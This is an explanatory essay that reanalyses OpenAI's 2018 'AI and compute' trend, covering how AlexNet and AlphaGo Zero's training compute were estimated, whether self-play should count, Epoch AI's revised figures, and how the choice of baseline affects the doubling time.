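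OpenAI's margin of a factor of two to three is close to the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its "Confident" grade. Its two looser grades allow a factor of 10 ("Likely") and about 30 ("Speculative"). Each model gets one grade for its training compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on whichever is least certain. AlexNet meets the "Confident" criteria on all three, since the paper also states the number of parameters and images.

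A factor of three in either direction gives a range of 1.6 × 10^17 to 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Every published figure in the table above falls within this range, including those that count multiply-adds once. The range is much wider than necessary for AlexNet because Epoch AI designed the grade for thousands of models, many with unknown utilization or incomplete descriptions.

In another respect the range is too narrow, because it allows only for errors in estimating one training run. Even the lowest estimate for the seven-network entry, 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP, lies well outside it, as does the ceiling for a year of trial runs. A reader who wants the compute used for the contest entry or the whole project needs a separate estimate.

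## How did OpenAI's 2018 analysis use AlexNet?

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and compute*. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's AI lab DeepMind. People often quote these results together, but the doubling time comes from a line fitted to 15 systems, while the 300,000-fold increase compares only two of them. OpenAI's chart shows AlexNet as a single network because Amodei and Hernandez ignored ensembles.

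### Which systems are on the chart?

Amodei and Hernandez tracked the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single GPU or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because they thought this was the best guide to how powerful the leading models are. Compute per model can also grow at a different rate from the total supply of compute, because only a limited number of chips can usefully train one model at once.

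OpenAI chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough published detail for an estimate. None of these conditions has a numerical threshold, and the choices are not entirely consistent. An appendix lists six results that used modest compute. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models, used 0.089 pfs-days, and a 2014 translation network used 0.018. Yet the main chart includes DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games with 0.000027 pfs-days, less than a six-hundredth of the translation network's compute.

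OpenAI published its calculations for 11 of the 15 systems. The other four appear only as points on the chart: GoogLeNet, AlphaGo Zero, its successor AlphaZero, and a program that played the video game Dota 2. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives AlphaGo Zero's value as 1,860 pfs-days.

The table gives the values in pfs-days. The last column uses the operation count where OpenAI published one.

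| System | Task | Operation count | GPU time | Relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Images | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1 |
| Dropout | Test of the dropout technique | – | 0.0021 | 0.4 |
| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | Images | – | 0.0062 | 1.1 |
| DQN | Atari games | 0.000027 | – | 0.005 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 | 16 |
| VGG | Images | 0.098 | 0.12 | 18 |
| ResNet | Images | 0.117 | – | 22 |
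| Deep Speech 2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 | 56 |
| Xception | Images | – | 5.0 | 930 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Design of image networks | 22 | 31 | 4,100 |
| Neural Machine Translation | Translation | – | 79 | 15,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 1,860 (Carey; method not given) | – | 344,000 |

DQN used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet even though it trained on more examples. It made 5 million updates with 32 examples each, for a total of 160 million examples to AlexNet's 108 million. But its network was much smaller, and needed about 2.5 million multiply-adds per example, compared with 724 million for AlexNet. In Synced's round-up of reactions, *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018), the journalist Dave Gershgorn picked out DQN's position as the most interesting part of the chart. Such a low point in the early years also makes a fitted line steeper.

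OpenAI's value for Google's Neural Machine Translation system is partly a guess. OpenAI started with a training run on 96 GPUs for nine days, which comes to about 2.4 pfs-days at 33% utilization. The version Google used in its product was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data but passed through it once instead of ten times, so it would have needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI used the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, as the multiplier and arrived at 79 pfs-days. Even if the range is right, the true value could be about three times higher or lower.

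### The fitted line and the endpoints

The straight line OpenAI fitted on its logarithmic chart implies growth of about 11.5-fold a year, which OpenAI described as roughly a factor of 10.

The two endpoints, AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, give nearly the same doubling time on their own. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 pfs-days, about 344,000 times AlexNet's 0.0054, which is 18.4 doublings. The ImageNet contest closed on September 30, 2012, and DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, about 60.6 months later, so compute doubled about every 3.3 months.

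60.6 months ÷ log₂(344,000) = 3.3 months

With the GPU-time value for AlexNet, 0.0058, the rise is 321,000-fold and the doubling time is still 3.3 months. The choice of date has a larger effect, since the June 1, 2012 date in OpenAI's online efficiency table would give a doubling time of 3.5 months. The contest's organisers released the training images two weeks after that June date, so the September date is better for the 2012 entry.

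The close match between 3.3 and 3.4 months does not show that growth was steady. A fitted line need not pass through either endpoint, and the endpoint calculation ignores everything in between. Deep Speech 2, from December 2015, had the highest published value up to that point. Compute doubled every 6.6 months between AlexNet and Deep Speech 2, then every 1.8 months until AlphaGo Zero, less than two years later. The faster rate depends heavily on how OpenAI counted AlphaGo Zero's self-play, the games it played against itself to generate training data.

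### The correction

OpenAI originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. It compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, which it put at 18 months. OpenAI said that growth at that pace would have produced only a 12-fold increase. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the original wording. OpenAI's current page gives 3.4 months for AI, two years for Moore's law, and a sevenfold increase at the Moore's law pace. OpenAI attached a correction footnote to the Moore's law comparison.

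The trend line probably did not change. AI Impacts also preserves the original chart caption, which gives a doubling time of 3.43 months for the line of best fit, so the first version of the text seems to have rounded it loosely. The difference compounds, so over five years compute grows about 145,000-fold if it doubles every 3.5 months and about 205,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months.

Changing the figure for Moore's law had a larger effect on the comparison. With the original numbers, AI compute doubled about five times as fast as Moore's law (18 ÷ 3.5). With the corrected ones, it doubled seven times as fast (24 ÷ 3.4), the ratio in the headline of Hao (2019), *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster than ever before*.

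That ratio matches OpenAI's "7x" only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is the total growth that a two-year doubling time would have produced over the period. From the contest deadline to AlphaGo Zero, that doubling time gives a 5.8-fold increase, so OpenAI probably used a slightly longer period.

### Why the trend starts in 2012

OpenAI's chart starts in 2012 because researchers seldom used GPUs for machine learning before then, so any of the results on it would have been difficult to achieve. OpenAI treated the years before 2012 as the first of four periods.

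In the second period, from 2012 to 2014, few groups had the infrastructure to train on many GPUs. Most results, including AlexNet, used one to eight GPUs, each with a top speed of 1 to 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and took 0.001 to 0.1 pfs-days.

From 2014 to 2016, large training runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, which were faster than earlier ones, and took 0.1 to 10 pfs-days. A common way to use several GPUs is to give each one part of every batch of examples. Adding GPUs this way means using larger batches, and the benefit of larger batches eventually shrinks, so bigger runs had limited value.

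In 2016 and 2017, researchers found ways around this limit for some applications. They got training to work with very large batches, and they used architecture search, in which candidate networks can train separately. They also used expert iteration, in which a program searches for good moves and a network learns to imitate the results. Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, and faster connections between chips raised the limit further.

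OpenAI concluded that better chips explained part of the growth, but the main cause was researchers using more chips at once and paying for them. Its calculations support this. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for about 5.5 days. Xception trained on 60 GPUs, each with 5.4 times the top speed of AlexNet's, for 30 days. The number of GPUs contributed a factor of 30, their speed 5.4, and the longer training time 5.5, which multiply to almost 900. For Neural Architecture Search, which used 800 GPUs for 28 days, the number of GPUs contributed a factor of 400 and their speed only 2.7.

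### The 2019 addendum

In 2019, OpenAI published an addendum that extended the chart back to 1959. The oldest system added was the perceptron, a simple learning machine. The additions also include NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits. The chart labels 11 older systems, but *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes the addendum as covering 10 papers.

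Where possible, OpenAI implemented the old models and used software to count their operations. Many of the original papers give little detail about the computers used, so OpenAI aimed only to get the order of magnitude right, whereas for newer systems it aimed to be within a factor of two to three. It left out expert systems, which attracted a lot of investment but follow rules written by people and have no training run to measure.

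OpenAI found that training compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every 3.4 months afterwards. At the older rate, a 300,000-fold rise would take about 36 years. The booms and busts in AI funding before 2012 had little visible effect on the trend.

On the 2018 chart, AlexNet was the first point of a single trend. The addendum also made it the point where a slow trend gave way to a fast one. The older values are very uncertain, but even if all of them were ten times too low or too high, the two trend lines would cross only about 13 months earlier or later, because the newer line is so steep.

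A bigger weakness is that OpenAI added older systems to a dataset that already began with AlexNet and then split the data at 2012. It did not report testing other dates. Sevilla and colleagues later got almost the same growth rate when they started the modern era in 2010.

In an interview, Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, Hernandez credited AlexNet with the change. Earlier learning systems had never worked well enough for people to keep increasing their investment, but AlexNet showed that neural networks would have valuable uses. Compute could then grow faster than the number of researchers, because training a researcher takes years, while gaming computers and cloud servers with suitable chips already existed.

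In the addendum, OpenAI wrote that the trend probably reflected both limits on the compute available and people's willingness to spend on larger experiments, but it warned against drawing strong conclusions from the data alone. Jeremy Howard, a founding researcher at Fast.ai, had been more dismissive of the original chart. He argued in a comment collected by Synced that researchers will use whatever computers they can get, so the chart shows only that more resources had become available to them. On that view, AlexNet may have helped attract funding, but the growth that followed is not evidence that progress required so much compute.

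### What early readers concluded

OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. It estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Most neural network compute also went into running trained models, so companies could repurpose some of those chips for training or justify buying many more. But cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a run, and physics would limit their efficiency.

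Carey tried to work out when rising costs would end the trend. Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold in about 0.97 years. The price of a given amount of compute was falling much more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, so Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

Carey started from a rough cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and asked how long anyone could afford to sustain the trend. A company willing to spend $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, could sustain it for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could sustain it for five to six years if it spent $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, a share comparable to the Manhattan Project's. If new hardware made compute a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last another three to four years. Carey therefore estimated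 that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

Carey's formula mistakenly treats 0.97, the number of years per tenfold increase, as the number of tenfold increases per year. With this corrected, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, and companies and the government would reach their limits three to six months earlier. This barely changes the conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast of OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who had told a congressional committee to expect the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technologies. Growth did slow after 2018, though Carey's figures were upper limits and did not predict when it would.

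Carey also asked which milestones the trend could reach before it ended. One was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, which might be enough for an AI to learn what a young adult knows if its algorithms were as efficient as the brain's. A middle estimate for simulating the brain is 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 7 million pfs-days over 18 years. The trend would have passed that amount within about 3.5 years. But estimates for this milestone range from 200 to 7 × 10^13 pfs-days. AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times the lowest estimate and could only play Go, so either that estimate is too low or a lack of compute was not the main obstacle.

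Carey suggested that readers who distrusted brain estimates ask whether AlphaGo Zero was as close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, as AlexNet was to AlphaGo Zero. Anyone who thought the remaining gap was larger should expect AGI to be more than six years away. However, AlexNet is an image classifier and AlphaGo Zero is a Go program, and the 300,000-fold difference in compute does not measure the difference in their abilities.

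Many people took the chart as a sign that very capable AI would arrive sooner than they had thought, but Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that it could just as easily mean AI would arrive later. If people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had overestimated how much progress each increase in compute produced and, as Carey's cost figures suggested, how long the growth could last. Garfinkel noted that in fields such as drug development, people usually see rapidly rising research inputs as a reason to worry about future progress.

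The first part of this argument assumes that people already knew fairly well how much AI had improved. If they did, learning that this progress took more compute than expected should lower their estimate of the return on compute. But someone unsure how capable the systems were could reasonably raise their estimate of the progress instead.

The argument is also weaker if abilities appear suddenly once compute passes some threshold, since past returns would then be a poor guide. Garfinkel thought a convincing argument for this possibility would be hard to make. It would have to estimate the threshold, show that compute would reach it before growth stopped, and show that reaching it would be nearly enough to produce systems that could do much of what people do. Even then, the chart might only move the expected arrival of such systems from, say, ten years away to five. Garfinkel also noted that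 the data cover only the best-funded projects, so they matter less if progress depends on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

Hernandez, who had commented on a draft of Garfinkel's essay, took the possibility of thresholds more seriously than Garfinkel did. In the interview with Koehler and colleagues, Hernandez suggested that human brains are mostly chimpanzee brains scaled up about fourfold, but acknowledged that others dispute this. If so, a modest increase in compute can sometimes make a large difference in ability. Hernandez called the 2018 result "a modest update towards more progress" and agreed that progress would probably slow if compute had been driving much of it and the growth in compute ended.

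## How much of the 300,000-fold rise depends on how AlphaGo Zero is counted?

Almost all of the 300,000-fold rise depends on counting the computation AlphaGo Zero used to generate its training data by playing Go against itself. OpenAI's 2018 figure includes that computation. AlexNet's photographs already existed, so its 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP covers only learning from them. Learning from the games took AlphaGo Zero about 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1,350 times AlexNet's total. Including the computation for playing the games makes AlphaGo Zero's total a few hundred times larger.

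### How AlphaGo Zero trained

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes two processes that ran at the same time. In the first, the program played games against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before each move. Each simulation followed a line of promising moves until it reached a position the search had not yet examined, which the network then evaluated in one forward pass.

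In the second process, the network learned from positions sampled from the latest 500,000 games to predict which moves the search had favoured and who had won. The improved network then played the next games.

DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero from scratch. The smaller one trained for three days and beat AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. The larger one trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master, which was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, by 89 games to 11. OpenAI's value is far too high for the three-day run, so it must refer to the 40-day run.

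### Learning alone

The 40-day network is convolutional, like AlexNet, so the same counting method works. It has 78 layers with 256 filters each, and each filter covers 3 × 3 points in 256 channels. Each of these layers applies its 589,824 weights at all 361 points of the board, which takes 213 million multiply-adds. The first layer adds 14 million and the output layers less than a million, for a total of 16.6 billion per position.

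During training, the network processed 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions:

16.6 billion × 2 × 3 × 3.1 million × 2,048 = 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP

Compared with AlexNet, each example took 23 times as much arithmetic, and there were 59 times as many examples.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about the network's size. Its main text gives 40 residual blocks (pairs of layers with a shortcut around them), but its methods section describes one ordinary convolutional layer followed by 39 blocks, and counts 79 layers in this part of the network, which fits 39 blocks. With 40, the result would be 6.5 × 10^20.

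The number of GPUs allows a rough check. Silver and colleagues used 64 for learning. If all of them ran for the full 40 days, each averaged 2.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The paper doesn't name the GPU, but that is about a third of the top speed OpenAI gave for the K80, a card it listed for two 2016 systems. OpenAI also usually assumes one-third utilization.

### Learning plus self-play

The program played 29 million games in the 40-day run. The paper does not give their average length. About 200 moves is typical for Go, and at that length the games took:

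29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 33.2 billion FLOP = 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The last factor is the compute for one forward pass, at two FLOP per multiply-add. It is not multiplied by three, because the network only evaluates positions during play and learns from them later.

Self-play therefore took about 490 times as much computation as learning, regardless of the network's size. Producing one new position took 1,600 forward passes, while learning from one took the equivalent of three. The program produced 5.8 billion positions, at 200 moves per game, and sampled 6.3 billion for learning, so it used each about once on average.

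The self-play estimate is much less certain than the learning estimate. It assumes a game length, and the number of simulations is also partly assumed, since the paper gives 1,600 for the three-day run and for its general procedure but does not repeat the figure for the 40-day run. The program also reduced the computation in several ways. It resigned hopeless games early, except for a random 10% that it played to the end. It reused the relevant part of each search for the next move, and the 40-day version could recognize a position it had already reached through a different order of moves.

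A smaller adjustment would raise the estimate instead. After every 1,000 batches, the program tested the new network in 400 games against the best one so far. Over the whole run that makes 1.24 million extra games, which would add only 4% to the self-play total but would have taken about 20 times as much computation as all the learning.

OpenAI's figure of 1,860 pfs-days is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half of the estimate above. Games of about 104 moves would explain the difference, as would counting each multiply-add as one operation instead of two. The gap is within OpenAI's stated margin of error. OpenAI's figure must include self-play, because it is 250 times the count for learning alone.

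The table compares these counts with AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17. The doubling times use only the two endpoints, 60.6 months apart.

| What the count covers | FLOP | Relative to AlexNet | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-day run, learning only | 6.3 × 10^20 | 1,350 | 5.8 |
| 40-day run, OpenAI's value | 1.6 × 10^23 | 344,000 | 3.3 |
| 40-day run, learning and self-play | 3.1 × 10^23 | 660,000 | 3.1 |
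| Three-day run, learning only | 7.0 × 10^19 | 150 | 8.4 |
| Three-day run, learning and self-play | 2.5 × 10^22 | 54,000 | 3.9 |

An error of a factor of two in the self-play estimate changes the doubling time by only about 0.2 months. Leaving self-play out lengthens the doubling time by 2.5 months or more and lowers yearly growth from about 12-fold to about 4-fold.

### Should self-play count?

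The argument for counting self-play is that AlphaGo Zero could not have learned without it. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games between people. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours, so the computation used for self-play produced playing strength that the existing data did not provide.

Self-play also accounts for most of the computation needed to repeat such a result. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that the main run of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, took about 41 TPU-years on 5,000 of Google's TPU chips, so only large companies and a few volunteer projects could replicate it. To reach a similar strength to Leela Zero, an open-source imitation of AlphaZero, Wu's program KataGo needed about a fifth as much self-play computation, and a count of learning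 alone would miss most of that reduction.

Leaving self-play out would also remove much of what OpenAI was trying to measure. Self-play games can run independently on thousands of chips, and OpenAI called AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero the most visible examples of this kind of parallelism.

The argument against counting the computation AlphaGo Zero used to generate its games is that most of the resulting rise over AlexNet comes from a change in where the data came from. People took and labelled AlexNet's photographs, and a count of operations leaves out that work. Counting data generation for both systems still gives a 300,000-fold rise, because AlexNet's data required almost no computation that anyone would count. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much more computation went into learning from a given kind of data, and a poor guide to fields such as image recognition, where the data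 already existed.

OpenAI did not apply the inclusive rule to every game-playing system. DQN, the Atari program on the same chart, also produced its own data by playing, but OpenAI counted only its learning updates. DQN chose each move with a single forward pass and no search, while one update on 32 examples took the equivalent of 96 forward passes. If it made about one move per update, counting its play would add only 1%.

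The larger figure is right for the total computation behind AlphaGo Zero, but 1,350-fold is more informative for comparing its training run with AlexNet's, because it counts the same activity for both systems.

### Epoch AI's revised value

Epoch AI's current table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is about 1,400 times AlexNet and gives an endpoint doubling time of 5.8 months. *Tracking large-scale AI models*, by Epoch researchers Rahman, Owen and You (2024), listed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two models above 10^23 FLOP, more than ten times larger than any earlier model. Epoch's value for AlphaGo Zero has therefore fallen by a factor of at least 150 since April 2024.

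The new value very probably includes only the compute used for learning. It is within 3% of the 6.3 × 10^20 derived above, and the two match to two digits if the derivation uses the 40 residual blocks given in the paper's main text.

Epoch AI's reason for the change is less clear. Its *Changelog* has three entries, dated from June 2024 to July 2025, and none mentions AlphaGo Zero or self-play. Epoch AI keeps its notes on individual estimates in the database. Its published formula for counting operations would exclude self-play if applied literally, but the documentation has no explicit rule about self-play.

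A new definition of training compute is not an obvious explanation either. In the *Epoch Database Guide*, whose last listed edit is from February 2024, Epoch AI already told contributors to calculate training compute from GPU-hours or from "backpropagation gradient updates" (the learning steps). Two months later, the value for AlphaGo Zero was still above 10^23.

### Other game-playing systems in the table

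Epoch AI's current value for AlphaZero, 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, also seems to leave out self-play. If it covered the 41 TPU-years Wu mentions, each chip would have averaged 8.5 × 10^10 FLOP/s, about a twentieth of the top speed of one of the gaming cards used to train AlexNet. Epoch AI's data on training clusters lists the same compute figure for AlphaZero alongside 5,064 chips. The chip count evidently includes the machines that played the games, while the compute figure leaves out their work.

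Epoch AI's estimate for KataGo probably follows the same rule, though the evidence is weaker. Wu trained KataGo on about 30 GPUs for a week, so the estimate of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP implies an average of 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU. That would be slow for 2019 if the estimate covered all the computation the GPUs did.

AlphaGo Lee does not seem to fit. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, three times as much as AlphaGo Zero's, even though Silver and colleagues describe its two networks as having only 12 convolutional layers each. If those layers resembled AlphaGo Zero's, learning alone would take about 120 billion training examples to reach that total, about 20 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used. Either AlphaGo Lee trained on surprisingly many positions or Epoch AI's figure includes compute for something besides learning.

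Two later systems have much higher values in the table. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, is listed at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, at 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Both also learned by playing games, but the table does not show whether their figures include the compute used for play. An estimate from hardware time includes any game play that ran on the counted chips, while an operation count includes only the passes that someone decides to count. Play could therefore be included for one system and left out for another, even if nobody meant to treat them differently.

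This makes comparisons among the game-playing systems unreliable. The table lists AlphaStar at 170 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, but including self-play would raise AlphaGo Zero's figure to nearly three times AlphaStar's listed value.

### Growth without AlphaGo Zero's self-play

Compute still grew quickly between AlexNet and other large systems. Epoch AI's table lists Google's 2016 translation system at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 14,000 times AlexNet's total. The two systems are 48 months apart, so the implied doubling time is 3.5 months. OpenAI's compute estimate for the translation system, which is partly a guess, is close to Epoch AI's, and the ends of OpenAI's range would give doubling times of about 4.0 and 3.1 months.

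The 3.5-month doubling time also depends on ending the measurement in September 2016. If AlphaGo Zero's self-play is excluded, the translation system was still the largest in the table when AlphaGo Zero came out in October 2017. Measured to that date, the compute used in the largest known training run doubled every 4.4 months.

OpenAI's fitted line is less sensitive to AlphaGo Zero than the endpoint calculation. A straight line through the 12 systems with known 2018 values, dated mostly from Epoch AI's table, gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4 for all 15. Counting only AlphaGo Zero's learning raises this to 4.0 months, and dropping the system gives 3.7. Adding AlphaZero, which was also on OpenAI's chart, at Epoch AI's current value brings the doubling time to 4.4 months. Self-play made the 2018 trend look steeper, but growth would have been rapid without it.

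The AlphaGo systems had less effect on the estimated growth rate once later models were added to the data. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis covered frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest at release, from 2010 to May 2024. A single exponential trend fitted to them grew 5.3-fold a year with or without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Both systems came out in 2017, near the middle of the period, so they barely changed the slope. AlphaGo Zero had more influence in OpenAI's data because it was near the end.

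Including the two systems matters more if the fit allows the growth rate to change partway through. With them, Epoch AI found that growth slowed around the start of 2018 to 3.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.8 to 4.1). Without them, the later growth was 4.2-fold a year (3.6 to 4.9). These rates double compute about every 7 and 6 months, respectively. Epoch AI preferred the fit without them, arguing that they were not typical of modern machine learning and had spent most of their compute simulating games to generate data.

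Even this difference depends on the shape of the fitted line. Epoch AI also tried lines that could break in 2018 and restart at a different level. It compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which balances accuracy against complexity. With the AlphaGo systems included, the broken line scored somewhat better than the one that only changed slope, and it showed later growth of 4.4-fold a year. Without them, the line that only changed slope scored slightly better and showed growth of 4.2-fold a year. If the better-scoring line is used in each case, including the two systems barely changes the estimate of recent growth.

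Those fits used the old values above 10^23 FLOP. At its current value, AlphaGo Zero is only the fifth-largest system in the table among those released up to that point, behind the translation system, Neural Architecture Search, AlphaGo Lee and an image model from Google. Excluding it from a new fit should therefore make little difference.

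## Does starting from AlexNet bias the measured growth rate?

Starting from AlexNet biases the measured growth rate only slightly. AlexNet was one of the largest training runs of its time, though probably not the largest. Starting from a larger run from 2012 or early 2013 lengthens the doubling time from 3.3 months to 3.5 or 3.6. Starting the trend in a different year, or choosing different systems for the rest of the chart, can change the result much more.

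### Was AlexNet among the largest runs of its time?

The table compares AlexNet with other large training runs in Epoch AI's data.

| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| KN-LM, a Google language model | June 2007 | 7.7 × 10^17 | 1.6 |
| SB-LM, a Google language model | June 2007 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 3.0 |
| RNN LM, a Johns Hopkins language model | September 2010 | 5.4 × 10^16 | 0.11 |
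| Deep Autoencoders, a Toronto image model | April 2011 | 3.7 × 10^16 | 0.08 |
| High Performance CNN, an image network from the Swiss institute IDSIA | July 2011 | 2.6 × 10^16 | 0.06 |
| CNN Committee, IDSIA's handwritten digit reader | September 2011 | 5.2 × 10^16 | 0.11 |
| Google's unsupervised image learner | July 2012 | 6.0 × 10^17 | 1.3 |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1 |
| IDSIA's network for microscope images | December 2012 | 4.8 × 10^17 | 1.0 |
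| DistBelief NNLM, a Google language model | January 2013 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 5.5 |

When the ImageNet contest closed, three earlier runs in these data were larger than AlexNet: the two language models from 2007 and the image learner, which trained on unlabelled pictures. On these figures, AlexNet never held the compute record, even if the 2007 models are excluded. But it may have used more compute than the image learner, because the two values differ by less than 30% and even Epoch AI's most confident estimates can be off by a factor of three. The full seven-network contest entry would have exceeded every other run in the table, but trend analyses count single networks.

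AlexNet took much more compute to train than other networks trained on GPUs. IDSIA trained its 2011 networks on four GPUs, and the larger ones took between 2.6 × 10^16 and 5.2 × 10^16 FLOP. AlexNet took 9 to 18 times as much on two GPUs. Google's bigger runs used 400 and 1,500 processors for the 2007 models and 180 for the January 2013 model.

The ranking is incomplete because Epoch AI lists 13 models from 2012 but has compute values for only eight. One of the missing values is for DistBelief Vision, an image network Google published that December. Companies may also have trained large models without publishing them. Filling in values for earlier runs could lower AlexNet's rank but not raise it, so it is safer to call AlexNet one of the largest known runs of 2012 than the largest.

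### Do word-count models belong in the series?

The two 2007 models work quite differently from AlexNet. Each predicts the next word from a table of how often short word sequences occur in a huge collection of text. Building the table takes one pass through the text, with no weights to adjust and no backward pass. The two models differ mainly in how they handle sequences that rarely or never appear.

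OpenAI described its trend as the compute used in "the largest AI training runs", so the 2007 models have a good claim to be included. They learned from data, and Google used hundreds of processors for each. Sevilla and colleagues include models that have an explicit learning component, experimental results, an advance on the state of the art and some sign of notability, such as more than 1,000 citations. These criteria don't require a neural network either.

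The main argument for leaving them out is that their values measure something different from AlexNet's. Counting words takes a lot of sorting and memory access but very little floating-point arithmetic, so the published figures presumably come from the number of processors and how long they ran. Those figures describe what the machines could have done more than what they did. AlexNet's figure counts the multiplications and additions that training required.

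The two 2007 models also used far more compute than other learning systems of their time. The trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to the years before 2010 ends at about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and the two models used roughly 4,000 and 7,000 times as much. A straight line fitted to these models and the neural networks together would describe neither group well.

It makes sense to exclude computations that don't train neural networks from a trend in neural network training, but a trend in the largest computations of any kind that learn from data should include them. AlexNet is a poor starting point for that broader trend because Google had used three times as much compute five years earlier. Epoch AI avoids the question by starting its main trend in 2010.

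### Did the deep learning era start before AlexNet?

In its 2019 addendum, OpenAI put the start of the modern era at about 2012. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010, although they consider the date open to debate. They argue that the features for which people remember AlexNet (its size, its depth, its use of GPUs and its margin over older methods) had all appeared in earlier systems:

- **Size:** In 2009, Stanford researchers used GPUs to train a network with 100 million parameters, compared with AlexNet's 60 million.
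- **Depth:** IDSIA had built networks with up to nine hidden layers, the layers between input and output. Sevilla and colleagues compare this with eight for AlexNet, but one of AlexNet's eight is the output layer, so their case is slightly stronger than they make it.
- **GPUs:** Researchers had described the value of GPUs for large-scale machine learning by 2005 and trained convolutional networks on them by 2006.
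- **Performance:** IDSIA's networks greatly improved on the best results in reading handwritten digits in 2010 and 2011. They also beat all the traditional methods in a traffic sign contest. The Johns Hopkins language model outperformed its competitors on a test that used text from the *Wall Street Journal*.

They also cite speech recognition, where researchers came to expect major advances from deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. A 2012 paper presented this as the shared view of four leading research groups. So in at least one large field, opinion changed before the ImageNet contest.

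These examples are good evidence that the methods existed before AlexNet, but weaker evidence that researchers were already using them at AlexNet's scale. Epoch AI puts the Stanford network at 1.0 × 10^15 FLOP. It had more parameters than AlexNet but used about 470 times less compute, because parameter count doesn't determine how much training a network receives.

The two accounts also differ on when GPU use became common. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that training large models on GPUs was already common by 2010, whereas OpenAI wrote that using GPUs for machine learning was uncommon before 2012. Neither gives a count, and a handful of examples is consistent with both descriptions, depending on what "common" means.

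Growth in training compute seems to have accelerated before AlexNet. In Epoch AI's data, the largest neural network training run used 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP in November 2000 and 5.4 × 10^16 in September 2010, roughly a ninefold rise in ten years. Two years later, AlexNet used about nine times as much as the 2010 run, which implies a doubling time of 7.7 months. That is much faster than in the previous decade, but less than half as fast as the growth OpenAI found after AlexNet. The exact rates are unreliable because they are based on so few data points.

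Sevilla and colleagues found no visible jump between the slow and fast periods in their larger dataset. The slow trend also changes little with its end date, with compute doubling every 21.3 months if the older period ends in 2009 and every 19.6 months if it ends in 2011. The data show that growth sped up around this time, but not whether the change came in 2010 or 2012.

### What happens if the baseline changes?

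The growth rate from OpenAI's two-endpoint comparison depends on the baseline. The next table keeps AlphaGo Zero as the endpoint, at Carey's figure of 1,860 pfs-days, and changes only the starting system. The other compute values and the dates come from Epoch AI.

| Baseline | Date | Rise to AlphaGo Zero | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KN-LM | June 2007 | 209,000-fold | 7.0 |
| SB-LM | June 2007 | 115,000-fold | 7.4 |
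| RNN LM | September 2010 | 3.0 million-fold | 3.9 |
| CNN Committee | September 2011 | 3.1 million-fold | 3.4 |
| Google's unsupervised image learner | July 2012 | 268,000-fold | 3.5 |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 344,000-fold | 3.3 |
| AlexNet, if it had used 3 times as much | September 2012 | 115,000-fold | 3.6 |
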